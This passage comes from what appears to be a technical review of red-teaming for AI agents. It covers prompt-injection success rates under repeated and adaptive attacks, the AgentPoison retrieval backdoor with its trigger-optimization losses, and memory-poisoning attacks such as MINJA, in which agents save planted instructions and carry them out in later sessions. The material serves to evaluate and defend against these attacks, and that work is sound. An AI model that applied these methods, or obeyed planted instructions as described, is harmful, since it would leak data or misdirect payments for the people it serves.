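If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the probability of at least one success in n attempts is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

With p = 0.005 and n = 200, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.995^200, or about 63 percent. On this arithmetic, an attacker who can send 200 invoices at almost no cost would more likely than not get at least one past an agent that withstands 99.5 percent of attempts. With 600 invoices, the chance would be about 95 percent.

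But attempts are not independent, so the formula can be badly wrong. If 200 companies use invoice agents and each agent fails independently on one attempt in 200, an attacker who makes 200 attempts against any one of them has a 63 percent chance of succeeding. If instead one agent always fails and the other 199 never do, the average rate per attempt is still 0.5 percent, but an attacker who picks one company at random has a 0.5 percent chance however many invoices he sends.

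With real agents, repeating an attack helps, but less than it would if every attempt were independent and equally likely to succeed. In CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, a January 2025 post, five attacks with different goals succeeded 57 percent of the time on average. When CAISI repeated each one 25 times, the average share that succeeded at least once rose to 80 percent. If every attempt had independently had a 57 percent chance of success, that figure would have been practically 100 percent, since the chance of 25 straight failures would have been less than one in a billion. The goals differed greatly in difficulty, and repetition helps little with a goal that the agent almost never carries out.

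Gray Swan's later competition has the same pattern. Opus 4.5 faced an average of about 324 attempts per behavior. If each attempt had an independent 0.5 percent chance of success, participants would have broken about 80 percent of the behaviors, or 30 of the 37. They broke 13. They didn't spread their attempts evenly, which explains some of the gap, but the successes must also have clustered on behaviors where the model was weak.

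Other dependencies help the attacker. He learns from each failure if he can see the response, and he can reuse a success. Several models in the competition began to fail faster after a few thousand attempts, perhaps because participants had found an attack they could reuse. But each failed attempt also gives somebody a chance to catch a real attacker, as Damianakis and Psounis (2026) point out in *AutoPI*. The firm's accountant would probably notice the strange invoices from Norling Paper long before the two-hundredth.

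The best remedy is to measure success within k tries directly, with a k that fits the attacker in the threat model. It also helps to report each goal separately, because an average gives them all the same weight. CAISI's average of 57 percent covered five goals, including sending a harmless email to a stranger and emailing the user's largest files to a stranger, deleting the originals and demanding a ransom.

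### Why the attacks have to change with the agent

In its exercise, CAISI tested an agent built on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which resisted known attacks much better than the previous version. The strongest known attack succeeded 11 percent of the time. CAISI and the UK institute then had red-teamers develop new attacks against this model using some of the tasks in a simulated office, and tested those attacks on held-out tasks from the same office. The strongest new attack succeeded 81 percent of the time. The new attacks also worked in three other simulated environments, so the red-teamers had found a weakness of the model and not a quirk of the practice tasks.

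That model is long out of date, but developers can still tune newer models against known attacks, so testers have to keep writing new attacks. CAISI made this point again in 2026, in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, to argue for holding competitions.

The broadest demonstration is *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025), by researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere. They tested 12 published defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injection, most of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero. For each defense, they chose the kind of attack they thought most likely to work. Their automated attacks used the familiar loop of attempt, score and revision. Attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of the defenses.

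One of the defenses marks the trusted text, and another repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Fixed attacks from AgentDojo succeeded against these two as little as 1 percent of the time, while adapted attacks succeeded more than 95 percent of the time. Adapting the attacks raised their success rate from 2 to 96 percent against Meta-SecAlign, a model trained to resist injections. The most resistant of four filters still let 71 percent through. The filter results apply to an attacker who can see the filter's confidence score, which an outsider normally can't.

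Nasr and colleagues also held a contest with more than 500 human participants. On a selected set of cases, the participants together found a working attack every time, while the automated search found one 69 percent of the time. This compares hundreds of people with one algorithm, so it doesn't mean that a typical red-teamer beats the software. Nasr and colleagues conclude that testers can never prove a defense robust, only try as hard as possible to break it and fail.

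Adapting attacks to a specific defense has also become easier. In *Locks Tested Without Burglars*, a workshop paper, coding assistants such as Claude Code read the source code of three defenses, identified their hidden assumptions and wrote attacks tailored to them, which raised attack success rates by up to 50–60 percent.

### Where current models stand

The newest models look nearly immune to attack on older tests. OpenAI's July 2026 announcement, *GPT-Red*, states that the company's latest models have saturated the commonly used robustness tests, meaning that the tests are now so easy that they no longer tell good models apart. Google DeepMind's *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) reports that replayed attacks from Gray Swan's arena succeed less than 1 percent of the time on recent Gemini models and some Claude models.

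Kurakin and colleagues then built a stronger attacker from 16 copies of a language model, split into eight teams that share notes and a ranking of the best attacks so far. Each copy can test up to 20 attacks per scenario, for a maximum of 320. In each of the 100 scenarios, the attacker tries to make the agent take an action that is unrelated to the user's task and usually harmless. In one, a user books a tutoring session and the attacker plants text meant to make the agent record a blood pressure reading.

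The table gives the share of scenarios broken within the stated number of tries.

| Model under attack | Gemini 3.8 Flash attacking, 150 tries (%) | Gemini 4 Argon attacking, 150 tries (%) | Gemini 4 Argon attacking, up to 320 tries (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 89 | 97 | 99 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 30 | 69 | 94 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 27 | 66 | 90 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0 | 13 | 34 |
| Kimi K3 | 93 | 95 | 99 |
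| GLM-5.3 | 93 | 99 | 99 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 97 | 99 | 99 |

Attacks on Gemini 4 Argon can thus have a success rate of zero, 13 or 34 percent on the same scenarios, depending on who attacks and for how long. If the attackers used all 320 tries in every scenario where they failed, they succeeded 34 times in more than 21,000 attempts, a rate per attempt of less than 0.2 percent.

These figures may overstate the danger. Google's additional defenses outside the model were off, and the attackers got detailed feedback, including partial credit for near misses. The attacks also had harmless goals, which a model may carry out more readily than a bank transfer. Kurakin and colleagues chose those goals to test whether a model follows instructions in retrieved text, separately from whether it recognizes a crime. They also argue that an attacker could assemble a harmful result from harmless-looking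 steps. Testing with harmless goals seems fair for an invoice agent, whose ordinary job is to send money to account numbers it has looked up.

Claude Haiku 5.5 looks much safer. Damianakis and Psounis tested it on 97 scenarios from AgentDojo. A single fixed attack succeeded in four of them, and up to 529 adapted attempts per scenario succeeded in six, or 6.2 percent. But they used Qwen3.6-35B, a fairly small open model, to write their attacks, and Google's table suggests that a weak attacker can make a model look much safer than it is. They did not test Anthropic's or OpenAI's strongest models because hundreds of attempts per scenario would have cost too much.

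Even a strong adaptive attacker may overlook a method that works. Damianakis and Psounis cite a Google DeepMind safety report in which a general attacker broke Gemini 3.8 Flash in 40 percent of scenarios within 150 tries. The general attacker was free to disguise planted text as a new turn in the conversation, yet an attacker restricted to that technique broke the model in 64 percent.

### The same attack, thousands of times

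Developers reuse successful attacks to train the next model, but an experiment reported in November 2026 casts doubt on whether a red team that finds thousands of them has done a better job than one that finds hundreds. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) describes the experiment, in which a group from the University of Waterloo in Canada, Zhejiang University in China and KTH in Sweden compared two automated red-teamers. One, PISmith (Yin, Geng and colleagues, 2026), trains a language model to write injections by rewarding it when they work. The other, RL-Hammer, is built on the same principle.

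Both tools attacked Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on 560 practice tasks. PISmith succeeded on 68.75 percent of the tasks and produced 7,132 working attacks. RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39 percent and produced 4,282. The researchers trained one copy of the model on each collection of attacks, then attacked both copies in three ways that neither had seen. In the worst case, the copy trained on PISmith's larger collection failed on 19 of 40 tasks, and the copy trained on RL-Hammer's failed on 11.

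The researchers attribute this to an attack tool rewording the same trick once it has found one that works, such as claiming that the user's task is already finished. Both tools have a check meant to enforce variety, but it compares wording, and RL-Hammer's developers had found that their tool could satisfy it by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text.

Forty tasks is a small sample, and the researchers picked them because simple attacks already worked there on the untrained model. The larger collection did worse in three of the four setups they tried. More importantly, the two collections came from different tools, so they differed in more than size. The experiment doesn't show that adding attacks makes a model weaker, or that training on PISmith's attacks was worse than no training. Damianakis and Psounis cite a more direct test from a project called ReTA, which added automatically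 generated attacks to the training data. Those attacks clustered around two templates, and adding them raised the success rate of an unfamiliar kind of attack from 25.7 to 30.7 percent.

Repetition is common among successful attacks. In the later of its two competitions, Gray Swan removed only character-for-character duplicates, and Dziemian and colleagues later found 63 nearly identical successes from a single participant, which together worked on 21 behaviors and nine models. When Damianakis and Psounis sorted successful attacks on Qwen3.6-35B by technique, more than 99 percent of those from one leading attack tool contained a false claim of authority. That tool broke 84.1 percent of scenarios using 21 of the 34 techniques in their catalogue. Their own tool, set to try every technique, broke only 42.9 percent but did so with 31 techniques. A buyer who compared only success rates would choose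 the first tool, even though the second found more kinds of weakness to repair.

A high success rate and varied attacks don't always conflict. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026), the trained attackers that succeeded more often also tended to produce more varied attacks, although an untrained model's successful attacks were slightly more varied still. OpenAI wants both from its automated red-teamer. In their technical paper on it, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) call for different styles of attack even on the same goal, and for attacks that change only what a real adversary could reach. An automated attacker that edits the agent's own messages can raise its success rate without finding any weakness an outsider could use.

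The Waterloo group addresses this with PIPETTE, a system that sorts successful attacks by technique and gives the attack tool an extra reward for using a new one. It also trains the agent to check before each action whether that action serves the user's request. Standard attacks then succeeded in less than half a percent of attempts on average. Attackers who could revise their injections about 250 times still succeeded on up to 10 percent of the 40 difficult tasks.

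## Testing an agent by poisoning its knowledge base

Most of the attacks described so far put a hostile text directly in front of the agent. In a knowledge base with thousands of entries, a search has to retrieve the hostile entry first. AgentPoison, a 2024 attack by Chen and colleagues, made this step part of a red-team test. The group planted a few entries in the knowledge bases of three agents, measured how often the entries were retrieved, and recorded what the agents did next. The agents ran on GPT-3.5 and Llama 3, which are now very old models, so the method and the way of measuring matter more today than the exact rates.

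### The attacker's access and aims

AgentPoison is a backdoor attack, in which the agent behaves normally until a request contains a trigger phrase. It leaves the model unchanged, whereas earlier backdoor attacks on agents required tampering with the model's training data. It assumes that the attacker can add a few entries to the agent's knowledge base and has a copy of the embedding model used for search, so he can work out in advance which entries the search will place close to a request.

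In the earlier notation, a = LLM(q, E_K(q, D)), the attacker adds a set of planted pairs A to the store D, which gives a poisoned store D′ = D ∪ A. Let q ⊕ x stand for a request q with the trigger x inserted somewhere in it. The attacker wants both of these to hold for as many requests as possible:

LLM(q ⊕ x, E_K(q ⊕ x, D′)) = a_m

LLM(q, E_K(q, D′)) = a_b

Here a_m is the malicious action and a_b is the correct one. The attacker wants the agent to still take a_b on ordinary requests, because repeated mistakes there would lead people to investigate.

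If the contractor who can edit the invoice agent's knowledge base changes the account number on Norling Paper's page, every payment to Norling will go to the wrong account, and Norling will complain within weeks. To plant a backdoor, he would instead add a few records of past cases in which the agent paid a large invoice immediately, each containing the trigger phrase. Nothing happens until an accomplice sends an invoice with that phrase in it, so a tester who tried a hundred ordinary invoices would see only correct payments.

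### Why the planted entries come up

A planted entry looks like the agent's other records. Its key is an ordinary request with the trigger inserted, and its value is the solution that the attacker wants the agent to imitate. The hard part is finding one trigger that works with almost any request. (PoisonedRAG, an earlier attack, aims its planted texts at particular questions.)

Chen and colleagues treat the choice of trigger as an optimization problem. They take a sample of ordinary requests q_1, q_2 and so on, write e(·) for the embedding of a text, and look for the x that minimizes

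L_uni(x) + λ L_cpt(x)

L_uni is the uniqueness loss:

L_uni(x) = − average over j and n of ‖e(q_j ⊕ x) − c_n‖

The double bars stand for distance. The store's ordinary keys form clusters in the embedding space, and c_n is the center of cluster n. Because of the minus sign, the loss falls as the triggered requests move away from the ordinary ones. L_cpt is the compactness loss:

L_cpt(x) = average over j of ‖e(q_j ⊕ x) − ē(x)‖

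where ē(x) is the average embedding of the triggered requests. This loss falls as they move closer to each other. The number λ sets how much compactness counts compared with uniqueness.

The trigger must also make the model likely enough to take the target action once it has read the planted entries, and the request containing the trigger must read naturally enough. Chen and colleagues measure readability by the probability that GPT-2, a small language model, assigns to the text.

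The two-number embeddings from the invoice example show why this works. The employee's request was at (3, 4), Norling's page at (4, 3) and the payment rules at (0, 5). Suppose the trigger moves the request to (−4, 3), and a planted record has its key at (−3, 4). The key is a different request with the same trigger. Its similarity to the employee's triggered request is 24/25 = 0.96, while the payment rules score 0.6 and Norling's page −0.28, so the planted record comes first. Without the trigger, the employee's request scores 0.28 with the planted record, which stays out of the top two.

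Both the uniqueness loss and the compactness loss are needed for triggered requests to retrieve the planted entries reliably. Without the compactness loss, triggered requests could be far from ordinary ones but scattered in all directions, so a new one might not be close to any planted key. Without the uniqueness loss, they could be close together but surrounded by ordinary keys, so genuine entries would compete with the planted ones for retrieval. Chen and colleagues tested this by removing one part at a time. On the question-answering agent with GPT-3.5, the retrieval rate fell from 65.5 percent to 25.5 percent without the uniqueness loss and to 38.6 percent without the compactness loss. Removing only the readability limit raised the rate from 65.5 to 67.7 percent, so requiring natural wording reduced retrieval only slightly.

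### Three agents and their stores

The driving agent plans a car's next movements and looks up similar situations among 23,000 recorded ones. The question-answering agent uses 10,000 passages from Wikipedia to answer yes-or-no questions that take several steps of reasoning. The health-records agent writes code to answer questions about patients and looks up requests it has solved before. It normally starts with four such examples, but nearly every attack worked on a store that small, so Chen and colleagues enlarged it to about 700 examples.

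The attacker wanted to make the driving agent stop suddenly, the question-answering agent take a particular false step of reasoning, and the health agent delete a patient's data. For the last two, the group replaced the solutions in good examples with malicious ones. For the driving agent, they picked genuine situations in which stopping had been correct and added only the trigger phrase, so that the model might come to associate it with stopping. A reviewer who checked whether each recorded action suited its situation would have found nothing wrong with these entries.

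Chen and colleagues use four metrics:

- ASR-r is the share of test cases in which every retrieved entry is a planted one. The rule is strict because some agents choose the best of the retrieved entries, and some defenses let the entries vote.
- ASR-a is the share of those cases in which the agent then takes the target action.
- ASR-t is the share of all test cases that end in the final harm, such as a deletion command.
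- ACC is the agent's accuracy on requests without the trigger.

The researchers tested each agent with two language models and two kinds of embedding model. Each agent's rates in the table are averages over these four combinations, and the last row gives the researchers' own averages over all twelve combinations of agent and models.

| Agent | Entries in store | Planted | Share planted (%) | ASR-r (%) | ASR-a (%) | ASR-t (%) |
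|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 23,000 | 20 | 0.09 | 81.2 | 80.3 | 57.5 |
| Question answering | 10,000 | 4 | 0.04 | 63.8 | 43.1 | 68.5 |
| Health records | about 700 | 2 | 0.29 | 98.4 | 54.7 | 61.6 |
| All three | | | | 81.2 | 59.4 | 62.6 |

The group also tested four older methods of choosing a trigger. GCG and AutoDAN come from jailbreak research, CPA poisons document collections, and BadChain plants faulty reasoning steps. AgentPoison had the highest retrieval rate in all twelve combinations and the highest rate of final harm in eleven. CPA beat it once, on the health agent with Llama 3, 72.1 percent to 65.6 percent.

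AgentPoison did little damage to ordinary requests. Chen and colleagues report that accuracy fell by an average of 0.74 percent. The change in individual combinations ranged from a loss of 4.0 points to a gain of 3.3. Poisoning is unlikely to improve an agent, so differences of a few points are probably noise.

### The headline figure

AgentPoison's abstract reports an "average attack success rate" above 80 percent on each agent, with less than 0.1 percent of the store poisoned. Only the retrieval rate is that high, and even that was just 63.8 percent on the question-answering agent. The paper's introduction reports the two rates separately, giving 82 percent for retrieval and 63 percent for the end-to-end attack. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) nevertheless repeats the abstract's claim of more than 80 percent "attack success" and doesn't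 mention retrieval.

The 59.4 percent for the target action is also easy to misread, because it covers only cases in which retrieval succeeded. Multiplying the two rates in each of the twelve combinations and averaging the results gives about 49 percent. So in roughly half of the test cases, the agent retrieved only poisoned records and then took the attacker's target action. The rate varied widely by model. On the health agent, both models nearly always retrieved the planted records. GPT-3.5 then took the target action more than 90 percent of the time, but Llama 3 did so in only 21.5 percent of cases with one embedding model and 7.7 percent with the other.

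The claim about the poison rate holds for two of the stores. Twenty entries in 23,000 are 0.09 percent, and four in 10,000 are 0.04 percent. But two in about 700 are 0.29 percent, nearly three times the stated limit.

This slip matters less than the one about success, because the share of poisoned entries is a poor measure of the attacker's effort. A search returns the few closest entries however large the store is. If the firm added 100,000 canteen menus to its knowledge base, the poison rate would fall, but the planted invoice records would come up as often as before. The number of entries an attacker has to write is a better measure, and it can be very small. In one test, Chen and colleagues planted a single entry and reported an average retrieval rate of 62.0 percent. Under their strict rule, that rate is possible only if the agent retrieves one entry at a time.

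### Ordinary mistakes counted as attacks

The question-answering agent has the highest rate of final harm in the table, even though it has the lowest retrieval rate and the lowest rate for the target action. If the planted entries caused the harm, we would expect this agent to have the lowest rate of harm.

The problem is clearer with BadChain, one of the baselines. With Llama 3 and one of the embedding models, the agent retrieved only poisoned entries for 1.2 percent of the test questions, or about three of 229. It took the target action in none of those cases, yet BadChain's rate of final harm was 45.1 percent.

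BadChain's 45.1 percent is probably explained by the paper's appendix, which defines the final harm for this agent as a wrong or unhelpful answer, such as "I don't know". With nothing planted, the same agent got 51.0 percent of the questions right, so an attack that did nothing would have scored about 49 percent, slightly more than BadChain. Some searches may have returned a mixture of planted and genuine entries, which the retrieval rate leaves out, but this isn't needed to explain the 45.1 percent.

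AgentPoison scored 72.5 percent in the same setting. A fairer estimate of its effect is the excess over the ordinary error rate, which was 23.5 percentage points in this setting and between 20 and 30 points in the other three combinations, still a considerable effect for four planted entries.

The driving agent's results have a similar weakness. An attack counts as causing harm if the agent's planned path deviates too far from the correct one over the next three seconds, and a poor planner will sometimes deviate that far without being attacked. With Llama 3 and one embedding model, the agent retrieved only poisoned entries in 12.5 percent of cases under the GCG attack, but 42.5 percent of cases were counted as harm. AgentPoison's harm rate in the same setup was 54.7 percent.

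For the health agent, the final harm is a command that deletes data, which should seldom happen by accident. In one combination with Llama 3, the target action followed retrieval in only 7.7 percent of cases, yet the rate of final harm was 68.9 percent. It is hard to see what caused so many deletions if the agent so rarely planned one.

A control run would have settled much of this. Chen and colleagues ran the agents without an attack, but for those runs they report only accuracy, not how often the final harm occurred anyway. A red team should apply the attack's success test to runs without an attack too. It should also test the planted entries without the trigger, and the trigger on a clean store, since an odd phrase may cause errors by itself. In *The Misattribution Gap*, Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026) use such comparisons to find the entry responsible for an incident. They run a case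 with and without a suspected entry, and in their tests this identified the responsible entry 87.5 percent of the time with no false alarms.

It also helps to choose a harm that rarely happens by chance. For the invoice agent, it is better to count payments to the attacker's account than to count all wrong payments, because an agent that misreads one invoice in ten would show a 10 percent attack success rate even without an attack.

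### Who could plant the entries

Critics of AgentPoison usually object that few attackers have the access it assumes. *Backdoor in the Loop* (2026) argues that planting documents can be difficult in real deployments. *MemPoison* (Wang, Chen and Yang, 2026) argues that attackers can usually only talk to an agent, not write to its database.

Chen and colleagues argued in 2024 that an attacker could tamper with an agent's knowledge store, because some developers leave the store to an outside retrieval service and others use collections that nobody has checked. An attacker can edit Wikipedia, for instance. They also found that triggers tuned to one embedding model often worked on others, especially those with similar training, and on OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002, which outsiders can use but not inspect.

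Editing Wikipedia is a plausible way to poison the question-answering agent's store, since its passages came from there. But a malicious edit has to survive until somebody copies the page into the store, and a worked answer containing a strange phrase would probably look out of place in an encyclopedia. The method is much less plausible for the other two agents, because strangers can't normally edit a car's driving records or a hospital's solved database requests. The realistic attacker there is an insider or a company that supplies or hosts the data.

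Needing to know the embedding model seems a smaller obstacle for an attacker, since many developers use public ones. Wang and colleagues developed their own trigger and tried it across eight embedding models. Triggers made for one model mostly worked on the others, though less well on aMPNet. The researchers link this to the way some models crowd all their embeddings into a narrow cone, so that even two random texts look similar. Models with more crowded embeddings tended to be easier to attack. Wang and colleagues expect their triggers to transfer less well to systems that combine embeddings with keyword search.

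The attack also requires someone to put the trigger into a request, which people who raise the objection usually don't mention. In their experiments, Chen and colleagues inserted it themselves. Wang and colleagues suggest that an attacker could hide it in a web page or email that the agent processes, choose a phrase that the victim is likely to type, or send the request himself. If the invoice agent includes the whole text of the invoice in its search query, anyone who sends an invoice can supply the trigger, but if it searches only for the supplier's name, there is much less room for one.

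*Backdoor in the Loop* assumes that the developer installs an embedding model the attacker has tampered with, rather than that the attacker can write to the knowledge base. The tampered model can keep returning one existing document of the attacker's choice without the attacker adding, editing or deleting any entry. Getting a firm to adopt such a model may be no easier than editing its wiki. But if a firm did adopt one, checking every entry in its knowledge base would not reveal the attack.

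So the objection limits what AgentPoison's rates apply to, but it doesn't make the test useless. For the invoice agent, the rates are relevant to an attack by the contractor or the company hosting the knowledge base, but they don't measure how often a supplier who can only send invoices would succeed.

### Retests on newer models

In *Stop Fixating on Prompts*, Mao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested AgentPoison on newer models as a comparison for their own attack. They kept the assumption that the attacker can write to the store. At least five people read the log of each test case and decided whether the attack had succeeded, which is a better criterion than counting any wrong answer as a success. The table gives the share of cases in which these readers judged that AgentPoison had succeeded.

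| Task | GPT-3.5 (%) | GPT-4o (%) | GPT-5 (%) | Gemini 3.0 Pro (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no questions (StrategyQA) | 55.9 | 55.9 | 53.7 | 61.6 |
| Questions across several articles (HotpotQA) | 27.2 | 30.4 | 30.0 | 31.8 |
| Health records (MIMIC-III) | 49.5 | 51.0 | 54.1 | 41.6 |
| Health records (eICU) | 78.5 | 82.6 | 77.4 | 75.7 |
| Questions about long videos (EgoSchema) | 40.6 | 41.8 | 36.0 | 38.6 |

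The newer models did no better overall than GPT-3.5. This is perhaps unsurprising, because the planted entries are examples to imitate, not commands. The choice of task made a much bigger difference than the choice of model. Mao and colleagues count a retrieval as successful even if not every retrieved entry is poisoned, so their retrieval rates aren't comparable with the original ones. In the original figures, AgentPoison oddly sometimes succeeded more often than it retrieved poisoned entries, but this never happens in Mao and colleagues' results.

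They also found more damage to ordinary work than Chen and colleagues did. With GPT-5, AgentPoison reduced accuracy from 80.8 to 75.6 percent on StrategyQA and from 72.3 to 61.6 percent on MMLU, a set of exam questions. The drop of about 11 points on MMLU might well prompt somebody to inspect the knowledge base. GPT-5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro are no longer current, so the results don't show how today's best models would do.

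Wang and colleagues changed the store instead of the model. They put one AgentPoison entry among 2,000 ordinary ones and sent each agent 100 requests containing the trigger. When the store kept the text word for word, the attack succeeded in 72 percent of cases with a personal assistant, 51 percent with a medical agent and 43 percent with a financial one. As a control, they planted the same kind of malicious content without a trigger. It never succeeded, so ordinary mistakes can't account for the other figures.

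They then repeated the test with three memory systems that use a language model to extract and rewrite what they store. AgentPoison succeeded in 31, 8 and 6 percent of cases with A-Mem, and never in more than 2 percent with LangMem or Mem0. The rewriting model often dropped the trigger as noise, changed its wording or stored it separately from the malicious content. AgentPoison thus depends heavily on a store that keeps its entries as written, as company wikis and document collections usually do.

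Rewriting can also serve as a deliberate defense, but the results depend on what the defender rewrites. When Chen and colleagues had a model rephrase only the request, the rate of final harm stayed at 50 percent for the driving agent and 62 percent for the question-answering agent, though ordinary errors inflate the second figure. For the health agent, the rate fell from 58.3 to 17.0 percent, a result reported only in the appendix. Wang and colleagues used four different models to paraphrase the requests and also the entries before they were stored, and AgentPoison never succeeded.

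Filters that discard improbable text can be applied to requests or to entries in the knowledge base. Chen and colleagues filtered requests, which lowered the attack's success rate against the driving agent only from 56.8 to 47.2 percent. Wang and colleagues filtered entries and blocked every AgentPoison attack at their two strictest settings. But their filter also discarded useful entries, and the agent's accuracy on ordinary requests fell from 89 percent at the loosest setting to 75 percent at the strictest.

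Newer filters can catch AgentPoison but miss other poisoned documents. Ahad and colleagues report that AprielGuard, a classifier whose training covered memory poisoning, flagged every AgentPoison entry they gave it. They then tried 70 documents of their own, which had no trigger and looked like ordinary company policies but led agents to put confidential identifiers into reports. AprielGuard missed 65 of them. A firm that tested this filter only with AgentPoison would get a perfect score and still be vulnerable to an attacker who writes a plausible policy.

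## How false entries get into memory and how long they last

AgentPoison requires write access to the agent's store. An attacker who targets a memory store may not need that access, because the software saves material from whatever the agent reads.

A poisoning attack is persistent if it outlives the session in which the agent read the planted text. David Kasabji, head of threat intelligence at the company Conscia, told O'Flaherty that an agent may act on a planted memory weeks later (*What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?*, 2026).

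Suppose the firm receives 60 invoices a month, and one of them contains an instruction to send copies to an outside address. If the agent saves this as the employee's preference and follows it every time, it will leak about 720 invoices in a year instead of one. A filter on incoming invoices can stop the attack only by catching the invoice with the instruction, because the others contain nothing suspicious.

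For this to happen, the software has to save the instruction, a search has to find it again, and the agent has to follow it. Any of these steps can fail, and in experiments they often do.

### Sharing a memory with the attacker

Writing to the store directly takes the most access, but an ordinary account is enough to plant false entries if an agent keeps one memory for all its users. Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this in *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* with an attack called MINJA. The attacker asks normal questions about a victim, such as a hospital patient, and adds a false reason for looking up a different patient. The agent makes the substitution, and the software saves the question with the agent's reasoning. The attacker then repeats the question with less and less of the false reason, while the agent copies the substitution from its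 own earlier records. The store ends up containing ordinary-looking questions with wrong solutions. When a doctor asks about the victim, the search returns these records as examples for the agent to follow.

Dong and colleagues tested MINJA on GPT-4 and GPT-4o agents for health records, online shopping and exam questions. On average, 98.2 percent of the attack queries produced a malicious record, and the agents then made the substitution in 76.8 percent of test questions about the victim. The substitution rate ranged from 57.0 percent on one set of health records to 98.9 percent for the shopping agent with GPT-4o.

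Genuine records can crowd out false ones. On the health records where the MINJA attack was weakest, its success rate fell from 68.9 to 31.1 percent as the number of other users' queries rose from 25 to 100. The rate stayed above 80 percent on the other health records and in the shopping test. None of the other users' queries concerned the victim, so few genuine records competed directly with the false ones.

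In *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026) put six correct records into the store before the attack to compete with the false ones. Two of the six were about the victim. MINJA's success rate fell from 62 to 6.67 percent with GPT-4o-mini and from 53 percent to zero with a small Llama model. The test covered only one pair of patients and used two attack queries, compared with 15 in the original experiments. It also retrieved records by similarity of spelling instead of by embeddings. The drop is still large enough to suggest that an attacker would have more trouble planting false records about a supplier the firm has paid correctly for years than about one it took on last week.

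A separate memory for each user would block this route, unless the attacker took over the victim's account.

### Saving what the agent reads

Someone who has no account with an agent can still plant false entries in its memory through material it reads, such as a supplier's invoices. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (Torres, Shrestha and Misra, 2026) tested this kind of attack on assistants that handle a user's email and calendar. In one scenario, an attacker's email falsely says that a colleague has a new address. The assistant saves the address, and the user's next message to the colleague goes to the attacker.

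The group tested 16 scenarios with five memory systems and four lightweight models. The assistants saved about 98 percent of the planted content and later acted on it about 60 percent of the time. The high save rate is unsurprising because most of these systems save something from every message. A standard prompt injection from AgentDojo was saved about as often, but it changed later behavior in at most 16.7 percent of cases, partly because its text did not match later searches.

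Huang, Zhang and Jia (2026), in *When Malicious Instructions Persist*, planted instructions in documents that a user gave to OpenClaw or Claude Code along with an unrelated question. Each instruction asked for an extra step in some future task, such as adding an outsider to every calendar event. OpenClaw saved the instruction in 73.7 percent of trials and Claude Code in 66.9 percent. In new sessions, OpenClaw carried it out in 55.5 percent of trials and Claude Code in 81.7 percent. Claude Code's second rate is higher than its first, so the later trials presumably started with the instruction already in memory. If so, the whole attack worked about 41 percent of the time on OpenClaw and 55 percent on Claude Code. Both agents ran on DeepSeek and Qwen models, so the results don't show how Claude Code would behave with Anthropic's models.

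A red team that stopped after the first session would have missed much of the damage. With Qwen3-Max, Claude Code leaked data in 6.4 percent of first sessions but 70.0 percent of later ones. OpenClaw saved 99.4 percent of the instructions in plain text, compared with 67.2 percent of those in PDFs and 54.5 percent of those in images. Huang and colleagues suggest that an agent is more likely to treat the contents of PDFs and images as untrusted because it has to open them with a tool.

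Agents also differ in how freely they save and load memories. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) identifies four occasions when an agent's memories are saved. A text may ask the agent to remember something, or the developer may have told the agent to keep whatever seems important. The software may summarize a long conversation to make room, or the agent may turn a finished task into a procedure for next time. An attacker can exploit all four, for example by repeating a claim several times so that it is more likely to be kept in the summary.

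The MPBench benchmark has 3,240 cases. Running on GPT-OSS-120B, the agent Hermes saved the planted content in 66.7 percent of cases, and 64.7 percent of the saved entries influenced a later session. For OpenClaw, running on the same model, the figures were 34.3 and 17.4 percent. Multiplying the two rates for each kind of attack and averaging the results gives an overall success rate of about 43 percent against Hermes and 5 percent against OpenClaw. Hermes has looser rules about what to save, and it loads its memory at the start of every session, while OpenClaw consults its memory only when the model calls a search tool. In many cases, the benchmark supplied the planted content in a block labeled as external data, so the rates might differ for agents that fetch the content themselves.

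False entries can also come from other agents. *MEMORY Wins All* (2026) reviews studies in which one agent passes a planted idea to the next, which then saves it to memory.

### One planted text, many later sessions

MemoryDojo, the November 2026 benchmark by Yang and colleagues, gives the most detailed picture of what happens after an agent reads planted text. The group joined tasks from AgentDojo into 155 trajectories, each a series of sessions that share one memory. The tasks come from four domains: office work, travel, banking and Slack. Of the trajectories, 93 stay within one domain and have 3 to 35 sessions each. Another 31 mix the domains and have 5 to 60 sessions. The last 31 use the same mixed tasks but start with a memory of about 50 harmless conversations.

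In MemoryDojo, the attacker only adds text to a single tool result, usually in the first session. Depending on the domain, the goal is to make the agent send a certain email, recommend a certain hotel, transfer 10 dollars to a certain account or send a certain Slack message. Except for recommending the hotel, an agent is unlikely to do any of these by accident. MemoryDojo therefore largely avoids a weakness of AgentPoison's figures, which count ordinary mistakes as attacks.

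Yang and colleagues follow the text through these stages:

- Insertion means that, after the session with the planted text, the memory contains the text, a reworded version or a recognizable part of it. The insertion rate is the share of runs in which this happens.
- Retrieval means that the search before a later session returns at least one such item. The retrieval rate is the share of all later sessions in which this happens.
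- Persistence, which has a narrower meaning here, is the retrieval of an entry that the software wrote or changed in the original session.
- Propagation is the retrieval of a planted item from an entry that the software created or rewrote in a later session.
- Behavioral reach means that the agent carries out the attacker's goal in a later session. Run-level reach is the share of runs in which it does so at least once, and task-level reach is the share of all later sessions in which it does so.

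If the agent never pursues the attacker's goal without first retrieving a planted item, then

task-level reach = retrieval rate × reach given retrieval

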